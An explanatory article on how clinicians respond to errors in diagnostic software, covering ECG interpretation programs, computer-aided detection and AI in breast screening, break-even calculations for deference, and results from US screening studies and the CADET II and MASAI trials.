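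Differences in patients and methods may help explain why the error rate was 39% in the Polish study but 2.2% in Japanese check-ups. The Polish patients had reported symptoms, and many were older. The software misread 46% of the ECGs from people aged 60 or over, compared with 32% for younger people. Kraik and colleagues also aimed to count every missed or false finding, including some that might not affect treatment. Neither the 39% nor the 2.2% is a good guide to how far a doctor should trust a particular statement. The Swedish results are more useful for that because they give the chance that a printed diagnosis of "atrial fibrillation" or "atrial flutter" is wrong.

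Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz repeat the 39% in their 2026 review, as evidence for the limits of rule-based software. It comes from one manufacturer's device.

### Heart attacks the software misses

When software wrongly reports a heart attack, the patient usually gets more tests, which may reveal the mistake, but a missed heart attack can delay treatment while heart muscle dies. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Iftikhar, Bond and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, half of them showing a STEMI. The software identified 58 of the 100 STEMIs and raised no false alarms on the other 100 ECGs.

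The software missed 42% of heart attacks, but its most common wrong outputs were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed", neither of which indicates that the patient is well. Clinicians are more likely to make omission errors when the machine prints "normal", so the miss rate overstates how often the software gives false reassurance.

Iftikhar and colleagues examined the records of 1,464 patients whom a Northern Irish hospital had declined for emergency treatment to open a blocked artery. Specialist nurses decided on the referrals after paramedics described the symptoms and the ECG. The software suggested a heart attack in 722 of these patients, although the researchers report that none had a STEMI. The nurses disagreed with the software in 380 of those cases, so they were not just copying it.

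Overall, the nurses and the software agreed on 54.1% of the patients, hardly more than would be expected by chance. But the study excluded everyone the hospital had accepted for treatment. Those patients would have included many with obvious heart attacks, on whom the nurses and the software probably agreed, so the low agreement is partly due to how the researchers chose the sample.

Software that correctly applies the rule for ST elevation will still miss some heart attacks, because their ECGs do not meet it. McLaren reports that in his own study of patients who received emergency treatment for a suspected STEMI, the software had not printed "STEMI" on 44.6% of their first ECGs. A quarter of the first ECGs fell short of the official criteria but still showed signs of a blocked artery that a skilled reader could recognise.

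A normal ECG cannot rule out a heart attack. GE Healthcare warns users of its ECG program that in a study of 391,208 heart attack patients, the first ECG was normal in 30,759, or about 8%.

### Whether an ECG labelled normal can wait

The American Heart Association recommends that patients with chest pain have an ECG within ten minutes of arriving at an emergency department, and that a clinician look at it immediately. In a busy department, physicians must keep interrupting their work to read these ECGs. Some researchers have proposed that ECGs the software labels "normal" could wait until the physician sees the patient.

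*Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG in Emergency Department Triage* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023) supports the proposal. At a large Massachusetts hospital, the researchers collected 2,275 ECGs that GE's software had labelled "normal" or "otherwise normal" (for example, a slow but regular heartbeat). Cardiologists disagreed with the label on 74 of them but found no STEMI. None of the patients had a final diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The result is statistically compatible with up to four missed STEMIs per 1,000 such ECGs. About 40% of the hospital's triage ECGs had these labels, so letting them wait would spare physicians many interruptions.

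Bracey, Meyers and Smith took the opposing view in a 2022 article titled *Emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG, including those with a computer interpretation of 'normal'*. McLaren agrees and describes a 50-year-old with chest pain on exertion whose ECG the software had labelled "normal". The physicians also missed the subtle signs of a blockage in a major coronary artery. They opened the artery 22 hours after the patient arrived, and by then the heart's pumping function had declined.

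This case shows that an ECG can be labeled "normal" when the patient has a dangerous blockage, but not how often this happens. An earlier review by a physician might not have helped, because the physician could also have missed the signs, especially with "normal" printed at the top of the ECG.

The two sides also focus on different conditions. Deutsch and colleagues looked for STEMIs, while their opponents worry about blocked arteries that do not meet the STEMI rule. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not directly address these blockages. They found no acute coronary syndrome among their patients, which is reassuring, but 98.6% of the patients went home from the emergency department and were not followed afterwards, so anyone sent home with an unrecognised heart attack would have counted as a success.

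Their sample also appears to be missing most of the eligible ECGs. The hospital sees about 8,000 patients with chest pain a year, and recruitment lasted nearly two years. If 40% of those patients had "normal" or "otherwise normal" ECGs, the study should have collected about 6,000 from them, but it had only about 1,300. Technicians had to put a copy of each ECG in a collection box, and many evidently did not. The missing ECGs may be much like the others, but they may also include more from very sick patients, since a technician dealing with such a patient could easily have forgotten the box.

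The cardiologists' readings may not have been fully independent of the software either. The researchers did not tell them about the study, but do not report hiding the computer statement from them. McLaren cites research suggesting that cardiologists who review ECGs without being involved in the patient's care are more likely to accept the computer's interpretation. If that happened here, the researchers judged the software against a standard it had influenced.

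The evidence gives reasonable support for letting these ECGs wait a short time for a physician to read them, at least with GE's software and if the only concern is a STEMI. It does not support leaving them unread, and Deutsch and colleagues say they do not mean to encourage this. A safe policy would also need to limit the wait. Nine patients in the study left before seeing a physician, and if their ECGs had been held until they were seen, no physician would have read them in time.

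### Deep-learning ECG systems

Deep-learning software learns its own criteria from large numbers of ECGs instead of following rules that people have written. It could therefore recognise a blocked artery even when the ECG does not meet the STEMI rule, if its training included enough correctly diagnosed examples. GE's program has had a neural-network tool for acute coronary syndrome since 2011, but in 2025 Kraik and colleagues still described manufacturers as slow to adopt such methods.

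The Cedars-Sinai researchers cite a 2021 comparison in which AI-generated reports matched physicians' final readings more closely than reports from GE's conventional program did, and needed fewer major edits. This is encouraging, but fewer edits, like a falling modification rate, do not necessarily mean fewer errors. A physician may leave a wrong report unchanged because it looks plausible.

Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz expect deep learning to reduce both missed diagnoses and false alarms and to approach the accuracy of cardiologists. They warn that a system's performance can drop catastrophically at a hospital with different ECG machines, unless the software first converts the recordings to a standard form. An error rate measured at the developer's own hospital may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate at other hospitals.

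The training data could also preserve old mistakes, because developers often take the correct answers from diagnostic reports in hospital archives. If physicians in those hospitals accepted wrong computer statements as often as the Swedish doctors did, some of these answers will be errors from the older software, and the new system may learn to repeat them. Having experts reread the ECGs would prevent this, but it is expensive for a large archive.

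A brief search found no study that measured how clinicians respond when a deep-learning ECG system is wrong, though such studies may exist. In *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (2026), the physicians interviewed thought AI could help less experienced colleagues but were cautious about whether the benefits would appear in everyday work. The study calls for tests that include emergency departments, different machines and poor recordings, and that track what happens to patients afterwards.

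Such tests would need to record the clinicians' decisions as well as the software's accuracy. In the Swedish study, doctors accepted about half of the wrong labels. If a better system made half as many errors but doctors accepted nearly all of them, about as many patients would still receive a false diagnosis.

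## Calculating what deference costs

Whether a clinician gains or loses by deferring to software depends on whether the software is right. For breast screening, a short formula balances these gains and losses to show how accurate the software must be before readers find more cancers with it than without it.

### The break-even point

Let s be the software's sensitivity, the share of cancers it marks. Let g be the gain in the reader's own sensitivity on those cancers from using the software, and l the loss in it on the cancers that the software misses. Suppose that an unaided reader finds a share a of the cancers that the software would mark and a share b of the others. Then:

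- unaided sensitivity = s × a + (1 − s) × b
- sensitivity with the software = s × (a + g) + (1 − s) × (b − l)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

net change in sensitivity = s × g − (1 − s) × l

In a group of 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer, software with a sensitivity of 90% would mark 54 of the cancers and miss six. Taib and colleagues measured a drop of 32 percentage points when AI missed a cancer. If l equals that drop, deference would make readers miss 6 × 0.32 = 1.9 cancers that they would otherwise have found. To make up for this, they must find 1.9 more of the 54 marked cancers, so g must be at least 3.6 points.

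These inputs are only illustrative. The 90% was reported for an early CAD product, and the 32 points come from ten readers using a different product on an enriched test set.

A loss measured in a test set enriched with cancers may not carry over to screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them showing cancer. Without AI, they recalled 81% of the women with cancer and cleared 67% of the healthy women. In the original screening of the same examinations, the figures were 61% and 98%, so the test had evidently made readers much more willing to recall. With AI, they recalled 75% of the women with cancer and cleared 86% of the healthy women. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it. The AI seems to have moved them partway back to their usual behaviour,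 and in ordinary screening they might not have recalled some of those 39 women even without AI.

The 90% may also be too high. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reports that CAD marked 36 of the 40 cancers that screening had found in the British trial, but only nine of the 20 interval cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a current AI product also detects most screen-detected cancers but only about half of interval cancers. If a quarter of the 60 cancers in this calculation were the kind that screening misses, the trial's rates would lower s to 79% and raise the break-even gain to 8.6 points, which is more than a reader who already finds 95% of the marked cancers could gain.

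### Measured gains and losses

Gains and losses cancel when s equals l / (g + l). The table applies this to three sets of results, with g and l in percentage points.

| | g | l | Software sensitivity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| **British trial** | 1.5 | 2.0 | 57% |
| **Test reported by Patient Care** | 0.4 | 7.3 | 95% |
| **2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues** | −9 | 18 | No level is enough |

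CAD marked roughly three-quarters of the cancers in the British trial, so it did better than break even, but the net gain was only 0.6 points. In the test reported by the medical news site Patient Care, radiologists' sensitivity hardly changed on the cancers CAD marked (82.7% without CAD, 83.1% with it), but fell from 37.4% to 30.1% on the cancers it left unmarked. The 2004 result is the least reliable of the three because its two groups of readers may not have been comparable.

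Gains can be much larger when people simply overlook things. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* describes an experiment in which untrained observers searched images for targets. Observers with CAD found 97% of the marked targets, and those without it found 81%. The software marked only 75% of the targets, but because the gain on those was 16 points, l would have to reach 48 points to cancel the benefit. Radiologists probably gain less because they have often already looked at the cancers they miss and judged them harmless, and a prompt helps little with those.

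### When a missing prompt is good evidence

The formula counts every cancer lost to a missing prompt as a cost, even when the reader was right to give the missing prompt some weight. How much weight it deserves depends on the software's error rates. Take 1,000 women, six of them with cancer. CAD with 90% sensitivity marks 5.4 of the cancers on average and misses 0.6. Alberdi and colleagues put the share of healthy cases with no marks at 27%, within the trial's range of 23% to 41%. That makes about 268 unmarked healthy women and 726 marked ones. The risk of cancer is then:

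- without a prompt: 0.6 / (0.6 + 268.4) = 2.2 per 1,000
- with a prompt: 5.4 / (5.4 + 725.6) = 7.4 per 1,000

A woman with a prompt on her mammogram has a cancer risk barely above the average of 6 per 1,000, because most healthy women have prompts too. Without a prompt, the risk is almost two-thirds below average. It is probably even lower than that, because the calculation assumes that women whose cancers CAD missed had no prompts, when some had false ones.

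The absence of a flag can be more reassuring with newer software. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies, pooled AI error rates at different thresholds for flagging a mammogram. Missed cancers ranged from 0.02% at a low threshold to 0.12% at a high one. These percentages are so small that they must be shares of examinations rather than of cancers. They imply a cancer risk of about 0.2 to 1.3 per 1,000 unflagged mammograms, depending on the threshold and on which examinations the percentages refer to.

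To use a missing prompt properly, a reader has to combine it with what the image shows. In the CAD example, 10% of cancers and 27% of healthy cases have no prompt, so a missing prompt multiplies the odds of cancer by 10/27, or 0.37. Suppose a reader recalls any woman whose chance of cancer is above 2%. If a faint shadow suggests a 3% chance, a missing prompt lowers that to 1.1%, and the reader can reasonably let the shadow pass. If a mass suggests a 40% chance, a missing prompt lowers that only to 20%, so dismissing the mass would be a serious error.

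Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe what users are doing. The term fits the reader who dismisses the mass but not the one who lets the faint shadow pass.

### Why this does not justify searching less

The reader who saw the faint shadow had searched the film before considering the missing prompt. A reader who searches less because there is no prompt replaces stronger evidence with weaker evidence. Readers with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 98.5%, as in ordinary double reading, are about 49 times as likely to recall a woman with cancer as a healthy woman. CAD is only 1.2 times as likely to mark the films of a woman with cancer as those of a healthy woman (90% against 73%).

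In the example of 10,000 women, about 2,690 would have unmarked films, including the six whose cancers the software missed. Unaided readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed. At that rate, a full search of the unmarked films would find about four of the six. A reader who skipped these films would save about a quarter of the work but miss those four cancers. A shorter search would make sense only if the reader used the time saved to find more cancers elsewhere than the shorter search caused them to miss.

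Few radiologists are likely to work out these risks accurately. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 28 radiologists, only three of them mammography specialists, estimated the chance of cancer without seeing a mammogram, using only the prevalence, the software's error rates and its result. Their estimates were 30 percentage points too high on average. They overestimated even when the risk was zero because the software never missed a cancer and had found none.

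If radiologists made the same error when reading real films, they would be too cautious after a missing prompt. In the reading experiments they were not cautious enough, so their response probably doesn't come from a conscious estimate of risk.

### Failing on the same cancers

CAD software can help a reader only with cancers that the reader would otherwise miss. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treat the reader and the software as two components of one system, in which one can catch the other's failures.

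In their simplest model, a cancer gets proper attention if either the reader or CAD notices it. Suppose CAD misses 10% of cancers and the reader overlooks 20%. If the failures are independent, both miss 2%, or 1.2 of 60 cancers. If the reader also overlooks every cancer that CAD misses, both miss 10%, or six of 60. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

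The covariance is positive when the same cancers tend to be hard for both, and zero when the failures are independent.

In the British trial, readers and CAD often missed the same cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues classed a cancer as difficult if at least half of the readers missed it unaided. Readers found about 90% of the 45 easier cancers and 31% of the 15 difficult ones. CAD marked 37 of the easier cancers (82%) but only four of the difficult ones (27%). By these counts CAD missed 19 cancers, although another table in the paper gives 15. With either figure, if the misses had been independent, the reader and CAD would both have missed the cancer in 6% to 8% of the readers' decisions about cancers, but both missed it in 14.3%.

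Newer AI and radiologists also missed many of the same cancers in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, a South Korean study of women who developed cancer in the other breast. The AI found 59.7% of the 454 cancers, and radiologists reading the mammograms found 53.5%. The AI and the radiologists missed the same 145 cancers, when about 85 would be expected if their misses were independent. The AI found only 66 of the 211 cancers that the radiologists missed.

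Software that fails on the same cases as its users is less useful to them, but it can also do less harm. The radiologists had found only 38 of the 183 cancers that the AI missed, so they could have lost at most those 38 detections by deferring to it completely. If the AI's misses had been independent of theirs, the maximum loss would have been about 98.

### Which of the software's errors matter most

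The simple model assumes that CAD doesn't change how readers judge what they see, and Strigini's group doubted this. Their second model therefore allows the reader's error rate to depend on whether the software has marked the cancer. For each type of cancer:

reader's miss rate = miss rate when marked + software's miss rate × t

Here t is the reader's miss rate on unmarked cancers minus the miss rate on marked ones. The overall miss rate is the average across all types, weighted by how common each type is. Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented but realistic figures.

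| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of all cancers** | 90% | 10% |
| **Software misses** | 7% | 41% |
| **Reader misses if marked** | 14% | 40% |
| **Reader misses if unmarked** | 18% | 90% |

Readers then miss 18.9% of cancers, or 11.3 of 60. If the manufacturer could cut the software's misses to a tenth for the easy cancers only, the software would miss 3.4 fewer of every 60 cancers, but readers would find only 0.1 more. The same cut for the difficult cancers only would prevent 2.2 software misses, and readers would find 1.1 more cancers. Better average sensitivity therefore doesn't guarantee better results for patients. Alberdi and colleagues suggest tuning software to the cancers that readers tend to miss, even if its average accuracy doesn't improve.

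Even perfect software would leave readers missing 16.6% of cancers in this example, because they sometimes dismiss a correct prompt.

A large t does not prove that missing prompts mislead readers, because the unmarked cancers within a group may be harder to see. The value of t may also change when the software does. If a manufacturer halves the number of cancers the software misses, but readers come to trust it more and their loss on each missed cancer doubles, they lose as many cancers as before.

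Shared failures also make a missing prompt a poor guide in the ambiguous cases where readers most want help. Suppose that CAD leaves unmarked 73% of difficult cancers, as in the trial, and 90% (an invented figure) of the harmless shadows that look like them. A missing prompt would then reduce a 3% chance of cancer only to about 2.5%, rather than to the 1.1% calculated from the average figures, and the reader with a 2% threshold should still recall the woman.

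### Weaker and stronger readers

The values of g and l also vary between readers. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed the British trial, which had found no average effect of CAD, to see whether the effect differed between readers. They scored each reader's unaided ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a reader who recalled women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

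The researchers fitted two statistical models, one for readings with prompts and one for readings without. Each estimated the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. The researchers took the difference between the two estimates as the effect of CAD and used it to help choose where to divide the readers and the cancers into groups.

With CAD, the 44 less able readers recalled the 45 easier cancers 1.6 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most able readers recalled the 15 difficult cancers 14.5 points less often (3.4 to 25.7). That is about 32 correct decisions gained and 13 lost. The net gain of 19 is close to the trial's overall net gain of 18 out of 2,994 decisions, so CAD's effects on the other readings roughly cancelled out.

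The harm to the best readers is less certain than the confidence interval implies. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were largest, which makes a chance result look more convincing. They also chose the best readers by their unaided scores. Some of the six were probably lucky in the unaided session and would have scored lower in another session even without CAD.

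Povyakalo and colleagues do not think this had much influence, because readers' ability scores were not significantly related to their sensitivity. But the relationship was close to significant (p = 0.08), so that result is weak reassurance. On the difficult cancers, the six readers' sensitivity fell from 40% to 26%, while the other readers had 29% unaided. If the six were really no better than the others at finding these cancers, a return to 29% would account for ten of the 13 lost decisions.

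The result is still plausible, because a reader can lose through deference only the cancers they would have found unaided. This means l cannot be larger than the reader's unaided sensitivity on the cancers that the software misses. A strong reader can therefore lose more cancers than a weak one, even if the weak reader follows wrong advice more often, as the least experienced radiologists seemed to do in the experiments with wrong BI-RADS categories.

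The evidence that missing prompts caused the harm is weaker. CAD left most of the difficult cancers unmarked, but the researchers found no significant effect in either the marked or the unmarked cancers when they analysed them separately. False prompts may have distracted the best readers instead.

### Missed cancers, needless recalls and wrong treatments

So far the calculations have counted only cancers found and lost. Software also changes how many healthy women readers recall, and a needless recall and a missed cancer do not do equal harm. One way to compare them is to decide how many needless recalls are as bad as one missed cancer. The 2% threshold used above implies 49. Out of 50 women who each have a 2% chance of cancer, on average one has it and 49 do not, so a reader who is just willing to recall them treats one missed cancer as equivalent to 49 needless recalls.

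Suppose the software in the main example doesn't help readers find more of the cancers it marks, and makes them miss 1.9 more of the others. At 49 needless recalls to one missed cancer, it would have to prevent 94 needless recalls to compensate. Readers with a specificity of 98.5% needlessly recall only about 149 of the 9,940 healthy women, so the software would have to prevent almost two-thirds of those recalls. But in a large US study that Alberdi and colleagues cite, recalls increased when readers used CAD.

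The answer depends heavily on the ratio. At 20 to 1, preventing 38 needless recalls would be enough, but at 100 to 1 it would take 192, which is more than the readers make in total.

No calculation can settle the right ratio between the harm of a missed cancer and the harm of a false positive. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* gives five-year survival as 90% for breast cancer diagnosed at stage 1 and 35% at stage 4. That gap overstates the harm of a typical miss, because many missed cancers are found at the next screen or earlier, before they reach stage 4. Some would never have caused harm, and missing one of those spares the woman treatment. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* lists anxiety, biopsies of harmless tissue, unnecessary treatment and higher spending among the consequences of false positives.

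A needless recall after a mammogram leads to further tests, which usually reveal the mistake, but a wrong treatment after an ECG may have no such check, as with the Swedish patients who stayed on anticoagulants after a false computer diagnosis. The calculation for ECGs therefore has to weigh the benefit of treatments that result from correct computer statements against the harm of treatments that result from wrong ones.

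The balance of benefit and harm from deference can differ between two diagnoses made by the same software. In the Swedish study, the software printed almost 14 correct labels of atrial fibrillation for every wrong one, but only two correct labels of atrial flutter for every wrong one. Suppose a label is as likely to change a patient's treatment when it is wrong as when it is right. Deference on atrial fibrillation would then do more good than harm unless an unneeded treatment did about 14 times as much harm as a needed one did good. For flutter, the benefit would be cancelled if an unneeded treatment did twice as much harm as a needed one did good.

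## What happened when screening programmes used the software

The break-even formula uses gains and losses measured in experiments. Screening programmes cannot supply those numbers, but they can show whether, overall, women screened with the software had more cancers found or more needless recalls. In the United States, CAD was spreading before researchers had much evidence of this kind.

### How CAD spread in the United States

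The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998. The early evidence came mainly from laboratory studies, which measured how many cancers the software marked on selected films. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of the screening mammograms of women with Medicare.

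The timing suggests the payment mattered. Clinics were also switching from film to digital mammography, which made CAD easier to use because staff no longer had to scan films first. In the registries Lehman and colleagues studied, the share of screening mammograms that were both digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year. Medicare paid about $7 for each use in 2015, and many private insurers paid over $20. Americans had about 38.8 million mammograms a year, and roughly 80% were for screening. If radiologists used CAD on 83% of the screening mammograms, they used it almost 26 million times a year, so $400 million works out at about $15.50 per use.

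### More recalls and hardly any more cancers

In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton published a study of 43 mammography facilities in three states. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes the "firestorm of debate" that followed. The team had data on 429,345 mammograms from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities began using the same CAD product during that time, so the team could compare their results before and after.

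| | Before CAD | After CAD | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 80.4% | 84.0% | 0.32 |
| **Specificity** | 90.2% | 87.2% | <0.001 |
| **Women recalled** | 10.1% | 13.2% | <0.001 |
| **Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms** | 14.7 | 17.6 | <0.001 |
| **Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms** | 4.15 | 4.20 | 0.90 |

Radiologists read 31,186 mammograms after the seven facilities adopted CAD. There were about 970 more recalls, 90 more biopsies and one or two more cancers detected than the earlier rates would have produced. The team estimated fewer recalls for each additional cancer detected, at 157, apparently because it based the estimate on the rise in sensitivity. Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so either figure could be far off.

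The rise in recalls is more certain. Before they had CAD, these facilities recalled slightly fewer women than the other 36 (10.1% against 11.2%), so some of the rise could be a return towards the average. But they ended up well above it, although their patients and radiologists had changed little. The fall in specificity was slightly larger when the team left out each facility's first three months with CAD, so the effect did not wear off quickly.

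This pattern suggests that false prompts caused commission errors. Overall sensitivity did not fall, so there is no sign of a large increase in omission errors, but readers could still have missed more of the cancers that the software left unmarked, as they did in the British trial.

Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) followed this up with a much larger set of film mammograms in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. According to MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*, the set included more than 1.6 million mammograms from 684,956 women, taken at 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reports that specificity was again lower with CAD, and that sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without it. According to the review *Artificial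 Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the cancers found with CAD were also no smaller and at no earlier a stage. They should have been if CAD had been helping radiologists catch invasive cancers sooner.

Not all American studies agreed. AuntMinnie reports that Gromet's group reviewed 231,221 mammograms in 2008 and concluded that CAD increased a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. Lehman and colleagues list that study among those that compare results with CAD to results from an earlier period without it. If so, any other change between the two periods would look like an effect of CAD. Lehman's group also cites a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, which found a significant rise in recalls with CAD but no significant rise in cancers detected.

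### The comparison of 625,625 digital mammograms

Lehman and colleagues used only digital mammograms, taken between 2003 and 2009 at 66 facilities. They did this because critics could object that radiologists in the early studies were still learning to use CAD and that film was going out of date. The 271 radiologists read 495,818 of the digital mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. The researchers linked the mammograms to cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

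| | With CAD | Without CAD | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 85.3% | 87.3% | 0.18 |
| **Specificity** | 91.6% | 91.4% | 0.58 |
| **Women recalled** | 8.7% | 9.1% | 0.35 |
| **Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms** | 4.06 | 4.10 | 0.86 |
| **Invasive cancers found per 1,000** | 2.91 | 3.05 | 0.30 |
| **Ductal carcinoma in situ found per 1,000** | 1.19 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000** | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

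CAD did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the total number of cancers found. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with the software does not explain the result.

The only significant difference in the table is in ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases later become invasive cancer, but others would never harm the woman. DCIS often appears on a mammogram as specks of calcium, which CAD was good at marking. The difference of 0.24 per 1,000 amounts to about 120 extra cases among the women screened with CAD.

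Radiologists using CAD found slightly fewer invasive cancers, though the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, CAD shifted their attention from some cancers to others without changing the total number they found.

Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. After adjustment, their odds of catching a cancer with CAD were 0.53 times their odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Because this compares the radiologists with themselves, the difference can't be due to better readers working without CAD.

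The interval only just excludes 1, the value for no difference, and this was one of several subgroup analyses. The result also rests on few cancers. These radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in that group as among all the women screened without CAD, about 226 of them had it, and the 6.3-point gap is about 14 cancers. Lehman and colleagues also advise caution.

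They questioned whether insurers should continue to pay for CAD. Fenton's accompanying commentary, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, called on Congress to end Medicare's coverage. A brief search found no account of what happened to the separate payment after 2015.

### One reader with CAD against two readers

The British trial CADET II gave a more favourable result, but it made a different comparison. It tested whether one reader with CAD could do as well as the two readers that British programmes already used. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the results for 31,057 women at three English centres. For about 29,000 of them, the same films were read both ways.

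| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found** | 199 of 227 (87.7%) | 198 of 227 (87.2%) |
| **Women recalled** | 3.4% | 3.9% |

The single reader with CAD found about as many cancers as the two readers but recalled about five more women per 1,000. The two arrangements did not find all the same cancers. If the 227 cancers are those that at least one arrangement found, both found the same 170, and each found nearly 30 that the other missed. The percentages would then overstate true sensitivity, because they would leave out interval cancers that both missed.

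The trial does not contradict the American studies, because it had no single readers working without CAD and so could not measure how many cancers CAD added. Two readers usually find more small cancers than one, so a single reader who finds as many has probably had some help from CAD. But some of the single readers might have done nearly as well without it.

The trial also does not rule out harm from missing prompts. Perhaps 29 women had cancers that the two readers found and the single reader with CAD did not. A missing prompt may have reassured the single reader in some of these cases, but a second reader would catch some cancers that the first overlooked even if CAD had no influence.

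### Why CAD did not help on average

As in the earlier British trial, the software may mostly have marked cancers that readers would have found anyway. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested CAD on 120 earlier screening examinations that readers had passed as negative, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. CAD marked 10 of the 11 cancers that readers should have caught, but only 5 of the 20 that showed minimal signs. It also marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer.

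Nineteen radiologists read these examinations. With CAD, their sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, and the share of cancer-free cases they recalled rose from 17% to 24%. The software of that time could therefore help with cancers that readers had plainly overlooked, at least in a test where a quarter of the cases were cancers. In practice, such cancers are much rarer and false prompts appear every day.

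Lehman and colleagues point out that, on the most optimistic estimate, CAD helps find one more cancer for every 1,000 women screened and makes 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on the same mammograms. The radiologist has to act on the one useful mark and dismiss the rest. A radiologist who habitually dismisses prompts will nearly always be right, but will probably dismiss some useful ones too.

Excess prompts best explain the rise in recalls at the seven facilities, because recalls rose soon after the facilities adopted CAD and little else had changed. In the later digital study, specificity was about the same with and without CAD. Radiologists may have learned to discount the prompts, or newer software may have produced fewer false ones.

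The lower sensitivity with CAD is harder to explain. It may reflect confounding, meaning that women screened with CAD differed from the others in some way that also affected the results. In Lehman's data, 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came a year after the previous one, compared with 58% of those read without it. A cancer that has had longer to grow is easier to see. In the 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% when the previous mammogram was 9 to 15 months earlier and 88% when it was 21 to 27 months earlier.

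Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but not for every possible difference between facilities with and without CAD. They adjusted for the year of the mammogram and the registry in the main analysis, but list neither among the adjustments for the 107 radiologists. If many of these radiologists changed from unaided reading to CAD during the study, the comparison is partly between earlier and later years.

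Deference could also explain the lower sensitivity. Suppose that CAD marked three-quarters of the cancers but did not help readers with those. By the net-effect formula, the 6.3-point fall among the 107 radiologists would then require a loss of 25 points on the unmarked cancers, the same loss as in the 2004 experiment. The two-point difference among all the radiologists would require a loss of eight points.

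The experiments make it plausible that readers missed more cancers because they deferred to CAD, but the American data cannot confirm this. If deference caused the extra misses, they would be concentrated among the cancers CAD had not marked. Neither the 2007 study nor the study of digital mammography reports which cancers CAD had marked, so it is unclear whether they were.

### From marking images to allocating readers

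CAD did not change how screening was organised. The same radiologist read the same number of mammograms and then looked at the prompts. Newer programmes also use AI to decide how many people will read each mammogram. This can save a lot of work, but it also means the software's errors can cause harm in a second way.

Suppose AI gives low scores to some mammograms that show cancer, so the programme assigns each of them to one reader instead of two. If each reader would independently find half of these cancers, two readers would find 75% and one would find 50%. Detection falls by 25 percentage points even if the single reader ignores the AI. If the low scores also reassure that reader, who then finds only 30%, detection falls by another 20 points. Only the second drop is automation bias, although a missed cancer affects the patient equally in either case.

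Programmes have used AI to sort mammograms into those for one reader and those for two, to replace one of the readers, or to act as a third reader. AI can also show a warning only after a reader has judged a mammogram normal and the software disagrees. When AI works as a separate reader, the human readers can form their opinions without seeing its output, so they could defer to it only later, when they discuss cases on which the readings differ.

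These European trials also set a harder test than the American studies did, because they compare AI with two readers and not with one.

### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest test so far because it was randomised. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of these mammograms went to a single reader, which cut the number of readings by 44%.

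Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the two-year results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

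| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
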